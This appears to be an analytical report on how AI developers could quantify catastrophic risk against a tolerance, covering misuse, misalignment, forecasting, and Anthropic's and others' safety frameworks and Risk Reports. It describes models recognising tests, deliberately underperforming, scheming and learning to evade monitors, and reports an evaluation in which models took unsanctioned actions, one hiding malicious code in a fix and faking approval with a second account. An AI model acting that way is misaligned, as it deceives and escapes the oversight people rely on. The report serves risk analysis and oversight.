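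Researchers haven't agreed on which approach is best. Jackson and Raman's paper, whose authors include Wisakanto and several of SaferAI's researchers, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It compares SaferAI's scenarios with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Such a network makes estimates easier to update after a new test result or incident. But it can require many probabilities, which experts find hard to supply reliably.

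The lack of agreement matters for regulation. The European Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art risk modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them. Two companies could follow the Code, choose different methods and get very different headroom figures from the same evidence. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, institutions that keep risk models up to date, and transparent disclosure with different levels of detail for different readers.

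### Separating those who imagine scenarios from those who price them

A developer can't estimate the probability of a scenario that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process to reduce this problem, based on how the American government examines terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb spreading radioactive material in Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose.

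For AI, one organisation would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group with experience in insurance would estimate its yearly probability and the losses it would cause. The organisation would publish the story with the estimates, then write another. Over time, the stories would cover more of the possible catastrophes, and the total estimate would include them.

Carpenter and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much an analyst misses without this process. If an imagined catastrophe has a yearly frequency λ and an average loss ξ, and the analyst would have noticed a share π of the risk anyway, the analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ. For an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year and an average loss of $100 billion, an analyst who notices 30 per cent of the risk produces an estimate that is $70 million a year too low.

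The separation is meant to make the estimates more sceptical. Someone who has spent weeks working out a catastrophe in detail may overestimate its probability. The underwriters are not attached to the scenario and can decide that its probability is close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

In an AI company, the greater danger is probably an estimate that is too low, because the company benefits from a low figure. Separating two teams of its own employees would do little to prevent this. The people who set the probabilities would need to be independent of the company, and their pay shouldn't depend on whether it releases the model.

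The insurance precedent is also of limited help, because in the Atlanta exercise insurers estimate the size of the loss but not the probability of the attack. A developer that reports headroom has already fixed the size of the event and needs its probability. Detailed scenarios make that probability harder to estimate. An attack on one street corner on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to estimate the probability of all the similar attacks it represents.

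The underwriters' answers can't be checked against what happened, because the events are imaginary. The mathematical model assumes that the errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. If the underwriters all shared the same mistaken belief about AI, writing more stories wouldn't correct it.

### Why misalignment is harder to estimate than misuse

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model might sabotage the safety research it is helping with, or copy itself to a computer its developer doesn't control. Anthropic breaks its assessment of this risk into parts, but rates the risk in words rather than numbers.

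To estimate misuse risk, researchers can start with what attackers already do without AI and estimate how much a model changes it. For misalignment, the chance that the model acts against its developer is zero without the model, so all of the risk is added risk. Researchers therefore don't need to subtract a baseline, but they also lack the historical evidence on which the rest of a misuse estimate depends.

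Counting attempts doesn't work well either, because a developer can't treat each copy of a model as a separate attempt with its own small chance of success. Five criminal groups may succeed or fail largely independently, but ten thousand copies of the same model share their training and may share a flaw, so either none of them causes trouble or a great many do.

Testing is also less reliable, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its model would sabotage its work if given the opportunity. If the test would catch such a model nine times in ten, a pass reduces that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If the model usually recognises the test, so that the test would catch it only one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance only slightly, to about 0.9 per cent.

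This difference affects the headroom. Suppose a model that would commit sabotage has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting a serious opportunity, a 10 per cent chance of then avoiding detection, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if undetected. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer whose model passes the test has a headroom of about 100 if the test is reliable and 11 if the model usually recognises the test.

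A year without incidents may not be very reassuring either. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a scheming model, one that deliberately hides its aims, would avoid behaving predictably. In their mathematical model, the chance of a catastrophe next year doesn't depend on whether one happened this year.

The effect of safeguards is also hard to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI with power stations and other engineered systems, whose parts fail at rates that engineers can measure and combine, whereas an AI system can discover and exploit new ways to fail. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of sabotage attempts today may catch fewer once the model, or its successor, has learned how the monitor works.

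A developer could avoid estimating the model's intentions by assuming that it will attempt sabotage. The developer would then estimate only the model's opportunities, its chance of avoiding detection and the resulting harm. It could instruct the model to attempt sabotage in a controlled setting and measure how often the monitors catch it, although the model might deliberately underperform to hide its abilities.

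This assumption makes the estimate more cautious and much harder to keep within a strict tolerance. With the figures above, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. To get back to the limit, the developer would have to cut the chance of undetected sabotage from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

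## How uncertain the estimate is, and what that does to headroom

A developer that estimates its risk from several uncertain factors gets a range instead of a single figure. Suppose its tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, its median estimate is 1 in 100,000, and it sees a 5 per cent chance that the true risk is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the range is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Multiplying several uncertain factors tends to produce this shape.

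For a lognormal range with median m and 95th percentile q, the spread is σ = ln(q/m) / 1.645 and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2). Here σ is 2.8, so the mean is about 50 times the median.

| Statistic | Risk per year | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Mean | 5 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

The median estimate of the company's risk is well below its tolerance, but the mean is five times the tolerance. The chance that the true risk exceeds the tolerance is about 20 per cent.

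The mean is so high because about seven-eighths of it comes from the worst 5 per cent of the range. A lognormal curve also allows a tiny chance of probabilities above 1, which are impossible, but capping them at 1 lowers the mean only from 5.0 to 4.8 in 10,000.

### Which figure to compare with the tolerance

A tolerance limits the chance that a catastrophe happens, so the developer should compare it with the mean of its risk estimates. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that its yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 companies in the same position, the 90,000 with the lower risk would cause about one catastrophe a year between them, and the 10,000 with the higher risk would cause ten. A company that can't tell which group it belongs to therefore has a mean yearly risk of about 11 in 100,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, because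 it doesn't depend on how high the higher risk is.

There is a reasonable case for reporting a high percentile instead of the mean. The mean depends mostly on the extreme end of the range, which experts know least about. If experts doubled the 95th percentile in the first example to 2 in 1,000, the mean would nearly triple, even after capping. A board may also want to be fairly confident that the company is within its limit, which it can't determine from an average.

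But a percentile can miss a small chance that the risk is much higher. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 with 96 per cent probability and 1 in 100 with 4 per cent probability. The 95th percentile is 1 in 100,000, which gives a headroom of 10, but the mean is about four times the tolerance. The mean therefore seems the right basis for the headline figure, with the 95th percentile beside it to show how far the range extends. A company that reports only the median will usually show more headroom than either figure would.

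### Why event-free years prove little

Years without a catastrophe would narrow the range very slowly. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A company would therefore need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000.

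Pooling data across companies helps very little. Ten developers observed for three years provide only 30 company-years, and even that count assumes they all pose the same risk. Their models also change so quickly that a year without a catastrophe under an old model is little evidence about the risk from the next model.

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when the *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Those flights could rule out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight. NASA's managers nevertheless put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at that risk, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

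Lesser incidents are more informative because they happen more often. Feynman observed that if the risk of failure isn't tiny, near failures will show up within a reasonable number of flights, as they did with the Shuttle. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, but officials took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe too.

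An AI developer could use small incidents to test its estimate of catastrophic risk. If its risk model implies that users will bypass a filter fewer than five times a month, and it happens twenty times, the estimate for a catastrophe that depends on the filter is probably too low. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since a risk model can be right about ordinary misuse and wrong about an AI that hides its aims.

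### When the reasoning is wrong

The range covers only what the developer knows it is unsure about. It does not cover a mistake in the risk model itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it isn't. Then:

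P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a company has a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 and calculates a risk of 1 in a million, so its headroom appears to be a factor of 10. It also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its reasoning contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 in 100,000, which exceeds the tolerance. More work on the same calculation can't help much, because even if it gave a risk of zero, the possibility of a flaw would use up the whole tolerance.

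A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for the worst errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained mistakes, though mostly in rounding and copying.

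"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds. The calculation can contain a mistake, the model can leave out something important, or the underlying theory can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that increased the yield. A developer could likewise understand its AI system well but leave out of its risk model the way people actually misuse it. An error of theory would be deeper, such as a mistaken belief that training can't produce hidden aims.

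Experts can overlook such flaws for years. Before physicists started up a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, an influential analysis estimated a risk of less than 2 in a billion a year that it would create matter able to consume the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion. A flawed argument doesn't mean that the danger is real, but the calculated figure deserves little confidence until someone finds and corrects the flaw.

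This applies even more strongly to more extreme figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of the chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster as below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Any plausible chance of a mistake is so much larger that the exponent makes no practical difference.

For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But if the calculated risk is 1 in a million, the true risk can be much higher but hardly any lower. A harder problem is that nobody knows what value to give P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument fails. In the example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would cut the total risk to about 2 in a million and restore a headroom of 5. A developer should publish the value it chose, since the result can depend more on that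 value than on anything the developer measured.

The chance of a flaw never reaches zero, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each of two arguments has a 1 per cent chance of failing and either is enough to show that the risk is 1 in a million, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1.1 in a million, and the headroom is 9. If half of the failures instead came from an assumption that both arguments share, the headroom would be only about 1.7. Two AI safety arguments that rely on the same tests of the same model therefore give much less headroom than two that rest on different evidence.

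### The record of such estimates

The Shuttle is one of the few cases in which people can compare the estimated risk of a catastrophe with what happened. Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, a thousand times the managers' figure. A former astronaut who ran Shuttle operations later gave NASA's estimate before the Challenger accident as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. A study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78.

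Decades later, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. Compared with that figure, the engineers' estimate was about eight times too low and the managers' about 8,000 times too low. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had about a 12 per cent chance of completing the first 24 without a loss.

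The recalculation may be somewhat pessimistic. A risk of 1 in 12 would produce about two losses in 25 flights, but *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk* reports that the programme had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights by 2004. Two losses are too few to be sure, but even the simple average of 1 in 57 is far above the managers' figure.

The managers' overconfidence explains only part of the error. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the *Challenger* flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. The analysis would have been too low because analysts didn't appreciate how seriously the vehicle could be damaged by leaking gas or by falling insulating foam, which later caused the loss of the *Columbia*.

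Nuclear power gives a similar result. The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4 per cent. Only Fukushima followed from a kind of failure the study had covered. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl, the operators did things that no analyst had included.

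Benjamin and colleagues use these and other records to suggest how much to add to a new system's calculated risk for unknown and underappreciated risks. For a familiar design developed without much time pressure, they would add an amount equal to the calculated risk. For new technology developed under significant time pressure, in an organisation that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, they would add four times the calculated risk. Under extreme pressure, they would add up to nine times. If an AI developer's calculated headroom were 10, adding four times the calculated risk would reduce it to 2, and adding nine times would reduce it to 1.

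These multipliers are probably too small for AI. Most of the data come from rockets, which don't look for ways around their own safety systems, as an AI might. Rockets also became safer largely because engineers corrected each hidden fault after it had caused an accident, and society can't let AI developers learn from catastrophes in this way. In the rocket programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the risk typically halved after about 40 flights.

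### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Expert forecasts of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ widely. If a regulator limited the whole industry's risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the forecasts that Noetel cites, which range from 2 to 12 per cent by 2100, would imply a risk about 3 to 17 times the limit.

Some people expect much worse. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, who wrote the critique of developers' frameworks that MIRI published, think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence with the present level of understanding. The other forecasts don't impose that condition, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, no statistic can reconcile a 2 per cent forecast with one above 50 per cent. Averaging them gives a figure that few of the forecasters would accept and that depends mainly on how many people from each camp the organiser invited.

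A forecaster's past accuracy can't settle the disagreement either, for the same reason that event-free years can't. It would take about 3,000 questions about comparable events, almost none of which happened, to tell a forecaster who is right to say "1 in 10,000" from one who should have said "1 in 1,000". A good record on elections or inflation shows that a forecaster can distinguish 60 per cent from 80 per cent, but it is much weaker evidence that they can distinguish two very small probabilities.

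People can estimate tiny probabilities well when they understand the mechanism. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, whose organisers know the chance of winning to many decimal places because they designed the draw. The mechanism of an AI catastrophe is far less certain, so a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is best read as a belief whose accuracy nobody has been able to test.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

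The MIRI critique examines frameworks that five developers published between December 2023 and March 2025. Its main criticism is that the developers write as if they understood the risks far better than they do. None of the frameworks provides a process for estimating probabilities. They list foreseen dangers and guard only against those, which amounts to assuming, without explanation, that all other risks are negligible.

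Several examples suggest that developers' frameworks understate the uncertainty in their risk estimates. A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities, but some frameworks treat it as an upper bound. They allow for false alarms but not for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Meta's framework counted a catastrophe only if the company could identify a causal pathway to it. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough, but limited understanding is a reason to give the risk a wide range rather than omit it.

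Anthropic also promised to argue that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. According to the critique, this covers each threat separately, not all of them together. A hundred unexamined threats, each with a yearly chance of 1 in a million, would use up a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so some of the details are out of date, but the general complaint still has support. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) find that developers often leave no safety margin when they apply their thresholds.

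The developers' natural defence for not giving a number is that nobody knows the probabilities and a number would suggest otherwise. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Carpenter and colleagues go further, arguing that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the possible events.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger*, argues that when doing nothing is also a choice, we have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts. The MIRI critique suggests that a company could state a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe through pathways it hasn't anticipated. Even an order-of-magnitude guess is useful, because a 20 per cent chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2 per cent chance. Outsiders would dispute the figure, and the critique counts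 that as much of its value.

NASA's history partly supports both sides. Its former head of reliability dismissed statistics as worthless, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) concludes that the agency's resistance to probabilistic analysis contributed to the accident. But NASA's managers did have an estimate, which was absurdly low. It became useful only when Feynman compared it with the engineers' estimate and asked why the two differed a thousandfold. A single figure of 1 in 100,000 from an AI company would deserve no more trust than NASA's did, whereas a published range with its reasons would allow that kind of comparison before an accident.

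### Margins, upper bounds and the chance of being over the limit

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, where the company promises to keep its headroom above some number, such as 5, to allow for what the estimate leaves out. The size of the margin needed depends on which statistic it applies to. If the company reports the median of a lognormal range, the table shows how much headroom it needs for the mean or the 95th percentile to also be within the tolerance.

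| 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Median headroom needed to bring the mean within the tolerance | Median headroom needed to bring the 95th percentile within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 |

A fixed margin of 5 on the median would therefore be more than enough for a well-understood risk but too small for the company in the opening example, which would need 50. If the company reports the mean, its estimate already accounts for the uncertainty within its range, so the margin has to cover only unforeseen dangers and faulty reasoning. The multipliers from Benjamin and colleagues give a rough starting point for the size of that margin.

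Companies can also mistake damage for a safety margin. When hot gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring's radius, NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers never meant the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. Similarly, if a model gets past two of three monitors and the last one stops it, the developer would be wrong to count the third as spare protection, because two of its safeguards failed.

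An upper bound, such as the 95th percentile, takes the width of the range into account. A company can therefore lower its reported risk by narrowing the range, which is welcome if it has gathered better evidence and harmful if it has merely become more confident. The company must calculate the bound for the total risk, not for each factor separately. Suppose the risk is the product of four independent lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the four upper values gives 81 times the median of the product, but the product's 95th percentile is only nine times its median. A company that multiplied the upper values would report a bound nine times higher than a competitor with the same estimates that calculated it correctly. An upper bound also doesn't protect against faults in the model used to calculate it. Ord and colleagues make this point about conservative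 estimates generally, which use the most extreme values a model allows but still assume that the model is adequate.

The company could also report the probability that it is over its tolerance, which is about 20 per cent in the opening example. A director with no statistical training can understand this figure and ask whether 20 per cent is acceptable. But it doesn't show how far over the tolerance the risk might be. Suppose two companies both report 20 per cent, because each has an 80 per cent chance of a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 20 per cent chance of a risk above the tolerance. For one, that higher risk is 2 in 10,000, so its mean risk is about half the tolerance. For the other, it is 1 in 10, so its mean risk is 200 times the tolerance.

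The mean and the probability of being over the limit are most useful together, because each gives information that the other lacks. A developer could print "headroom 0.2, with a 20 per cent chance that the risk is above the tolerance" and add a separate line with its allowance for unforeseen dangers and errors of reasoning. The developer should keep that allowance visible because it is the part most open to argument. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team make the assessment, a second try to show that the risk is real, and the two criticise each other's work in several rounds. The second team could propose the allowance.

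Better evidence can change the headroom a great deal even if the models stay the same. If research lowered the 95th percentile in the opening example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and left the median unchanged, the headroom based on the mean would rise from 0.2 to nearly 4. But better evidence can also lower the headroom. The developer that was 90 per cent sure of a risk of 1 in 100,000 has a headroom of 0.9. If it commissions a study that settles the question, it has a 90 per cent chance of learning that its headroom is 10 and a 10 per cent chance of learning that it is 0.1. Before the study begins, it should decide which activities it would suspend if the headroom turns out to be 0.1.

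## What developers publish at present

A reader needs a developer's tolerance and its risk estimate for the same event to work out its headroom. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they identify and limit catastrophic risk. A tolerance would normally appear in these frameworks. Anthropic comes closest to supplying the estimate because it also publishes regular assessments of the risk that remains after its safeguards.

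### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from Campos and colleagues, who had adapted them from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. For each of the 780 scores, the SaferAI researchers gave quotations from the framework, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

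Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any developer on each criterion would score only 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
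| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stating a tolerance belongs to the second row, where developers have the least to copy from one another. A developer with weak governance could improve a great deal by imitating its competitors, but one that wanted to declare a tolerance would find no good example, because all twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on defining one. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or verbal.

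Three of the researchers, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, helped write the framework that supplied the criteria, so the scores partly measure how far developers are from SaferAI's ideal. The scores also reflect what companies write, which may differ from what they do. Neither weakness much affects the finding about tolerances, because anyone can check whether a document states one. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment, but the main text of the current version, 3.4, still declares no numerical tolerance.

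Even if developers published their headroom, their frameworks often don't specify what would happen when it ran out. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who at an insurer would check whether managers were reporting breaches of a limit.

### Limits on test results

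xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 did contain numerical limits. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

A model's distance below these limits does not measure how far its risk lies below a tolerance. A model that answered 1 in 50 restricted requests would be below the first limit by a factor of 2.5. If its successor also answered 1 in 50, but each answer was twice as useful to an attacker, the factor would still be 2.5 although the risk had doubled. The MASK limit is even less like a tolerance, because a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would pass, and nothing connects that percentage with a probability of catastrophe.

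Anthropic's policy also sets a numerical threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI seems likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August assessment, gives scores from a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. The scores show that the models are getting closer to a level of ability, but they do not measure how much more dangerous that makes them.

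OpenAI and Google DeepMind also based their 2025 frameworks on capability levels. OpenAI required safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model at its High threshold. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and had a company governance body judge whether the safety case for releasing a model was adequate. The frameworks specified when the companies would take extra precautions, but not how much risk they would accept afterwards.

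### What Anthropic must put in a Risk Report

Anthropic's policy requires a report that comes much closer to a risk estimate. For each type of threat, Anthropic must analyse the "remaining absolute risk" after its safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits of its work justify it. The report covers every public model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. These internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

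This scope suits headroom reporting because it covers all the company's activities instead of one product. If Anthropic decided between reports to start using such models internally, it must also review that decision and say whether it still appears reasonable. Most of this procedure would be familiar to an insurance supervisor.

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their conclusions are verbal ratings. In the summary of its first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, Anthropic rated four threats but gave no probabilities. The August column below is based on press reports and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

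| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

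The blog post describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic's own table for February lists it as "very low". If the ratings were numbers, a reader would notice at once if an account of the change started from the wrong value.

Developers have a respectable reason for avoiding numbers. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* explains that Anthropic called an earlier assessment a "risk report" because, in other fields, "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, and AI safety has not reached that standard. But calling the assessment a "risk report" does not explain what "very low" means. A company that can choose between "low" and "very low" must have some idea of the difference, and it could publish that idea as a wide numerical range.

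Anthropic has been more specific about severity than about probability. In February, it said it was prioritising the risk of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example an increase of 50 per cent or more. If that likelihood was 4 per cent to begin with, such sabotage would raise it to at least 6 per cent. This definition of the harm is usable, but a reader would also need the probability of such sabotage to estimate the risk.

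Anthropic has also used "absolute risk" in two senses. In the February report, it meant the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In version 3.4 of the policy, it means the risk left after Anthropic's own safeguards. If ten similar companies posed independent risks, the first figure would be about ten times the second. A reader comparing "very low" in February with "low" in August would first have to establish that both ratings used the same definition.

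### Why a cost-benefit test doesn't supply a tolerance

Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing it allowed the company to do potentially beneficial things, including researching safety and informing the world about AI.

A test that weighs risk against benefits has no fixed limit from which to measure headroom. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe because it thinks the benefits are worth it. If it later decides that the benefits are five times as large, it can accept a 1 in 2,000 chance without breaking any rule. The new view may be honest and even correct, but an outsider would see only that the risk was judged acceptable both times.

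Weighing benefits against risks is sensible, since a limit that ignored benefits could block a model that would save many lives. But Anthropic estimates both the risks and the benefits, and the benefit it cites is partly its own continued place at the front of the industry. A company is badly placed to judge how much the world would lose without it. Anthropic could keep weighing the two and add a tolerance by stating the highest risk it would accept at its present estimate of the benefits.

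### Three factors and eight claims

The August *Risk Report* contains Anthropic's most formal argument about misalignment. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides the main part of this risk into three kinds:

- known misalignment, such as improper actions that models have already taken to complete difficult tasks
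- unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects a model's behaviour in a broad range of situations
- unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context and so may not appear in tests

For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that goes unmitigated

SaferAI uses the same type of calculation for cyberattacks, and anyone who had numbers for the three factors could compare the result with a tolerance. Anthropic instead supports its conclusion with eight claims in words. For example, it calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and any catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

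The result depends heavily on what such words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10 per cent. Suppose safeguards had a 60 per cent chance of preventing the harm, and unprevented misalignment had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The yearly risk would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 250, if Anthropic meant 10 per cent by "very unlikely", and 1 in 250,000 if it meant 1 in 10,000. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the company's risk would be 40 times its limit in the first case, and it would have a headroom of 25 in the second.

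Combining the factors also requires accounting for any dependence between them. Mowshowitz objects that if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it, the safeguards have probably also failed to mitigate it. Noticing misalignment and mitigating it both depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to think and act undetected by oversight.

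Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the models do have this ability. If they don't, the chance of hidden pervasive misalignment is 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent of the harm gets past the safeguards. If they do, the figures are 5 per cent and 90 per cent. Most of the chance of misalignment comes from the second case, so the share of harm that gets past the safeguards, given that misalignment has occurred, is 79 per cent. Averaging the two shares by the probability of each case would instead give 27 per cent, and make the risk about a third of its true value. Anthropic partly allows for this, since it is less confident about mitigating pervasive misalignment than the other two kinds, and it acknowledges that several other claims would fail if the first were false.

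To cover what the three kinds leave out, Anthropic also argues that its list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Mowshowitz doubts the first claim, because a company that prepares for eight listed dangers learns little about how it would cope with an unlisted one. On the second, he points out that the total risk can't be "very low" if one component is "low", which would be obvious if the risks were given as numbers.

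### From "very low" to "low"

Before August, Anthropic kept describing the risk from misalignment as "very low" while its assessment of that risk rose. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used almost the same phrase for newer models. In April, Anthropic called the risk associated with Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. An outsider could tell from this that the risk had grown, but not whether it had grown by 10% or by a factor of ten.

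Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the move to "low" in August followed incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the move mainly to an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute removed the models' normal safeguards, deliberately gave them internet access, and ran one challenge 122 times in late July. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to a piece of public software, and used a second account to make the change look approved.

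Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of these runs. According to a news report on Webull, it said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it was less certain. The August rating therefore includes an allowance for the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend such an allowance, and Anthropic deserves credit for making one against its own interest. But it combined the allowance and the estimate in a single rating. If it had published them separately, readers could see how much the incidents had reduced its confidence and whether it later removed the allowance.

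The most informative numbers in the August report show how much of its internal AI traffic Anthropic monitors. Automated monitors check samples of this traffic after the event. According to the blog post, one monitor examines 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. All the incidents behind the higher rating happened in the traffic with 0.2 per cent coverage, according to the same post.

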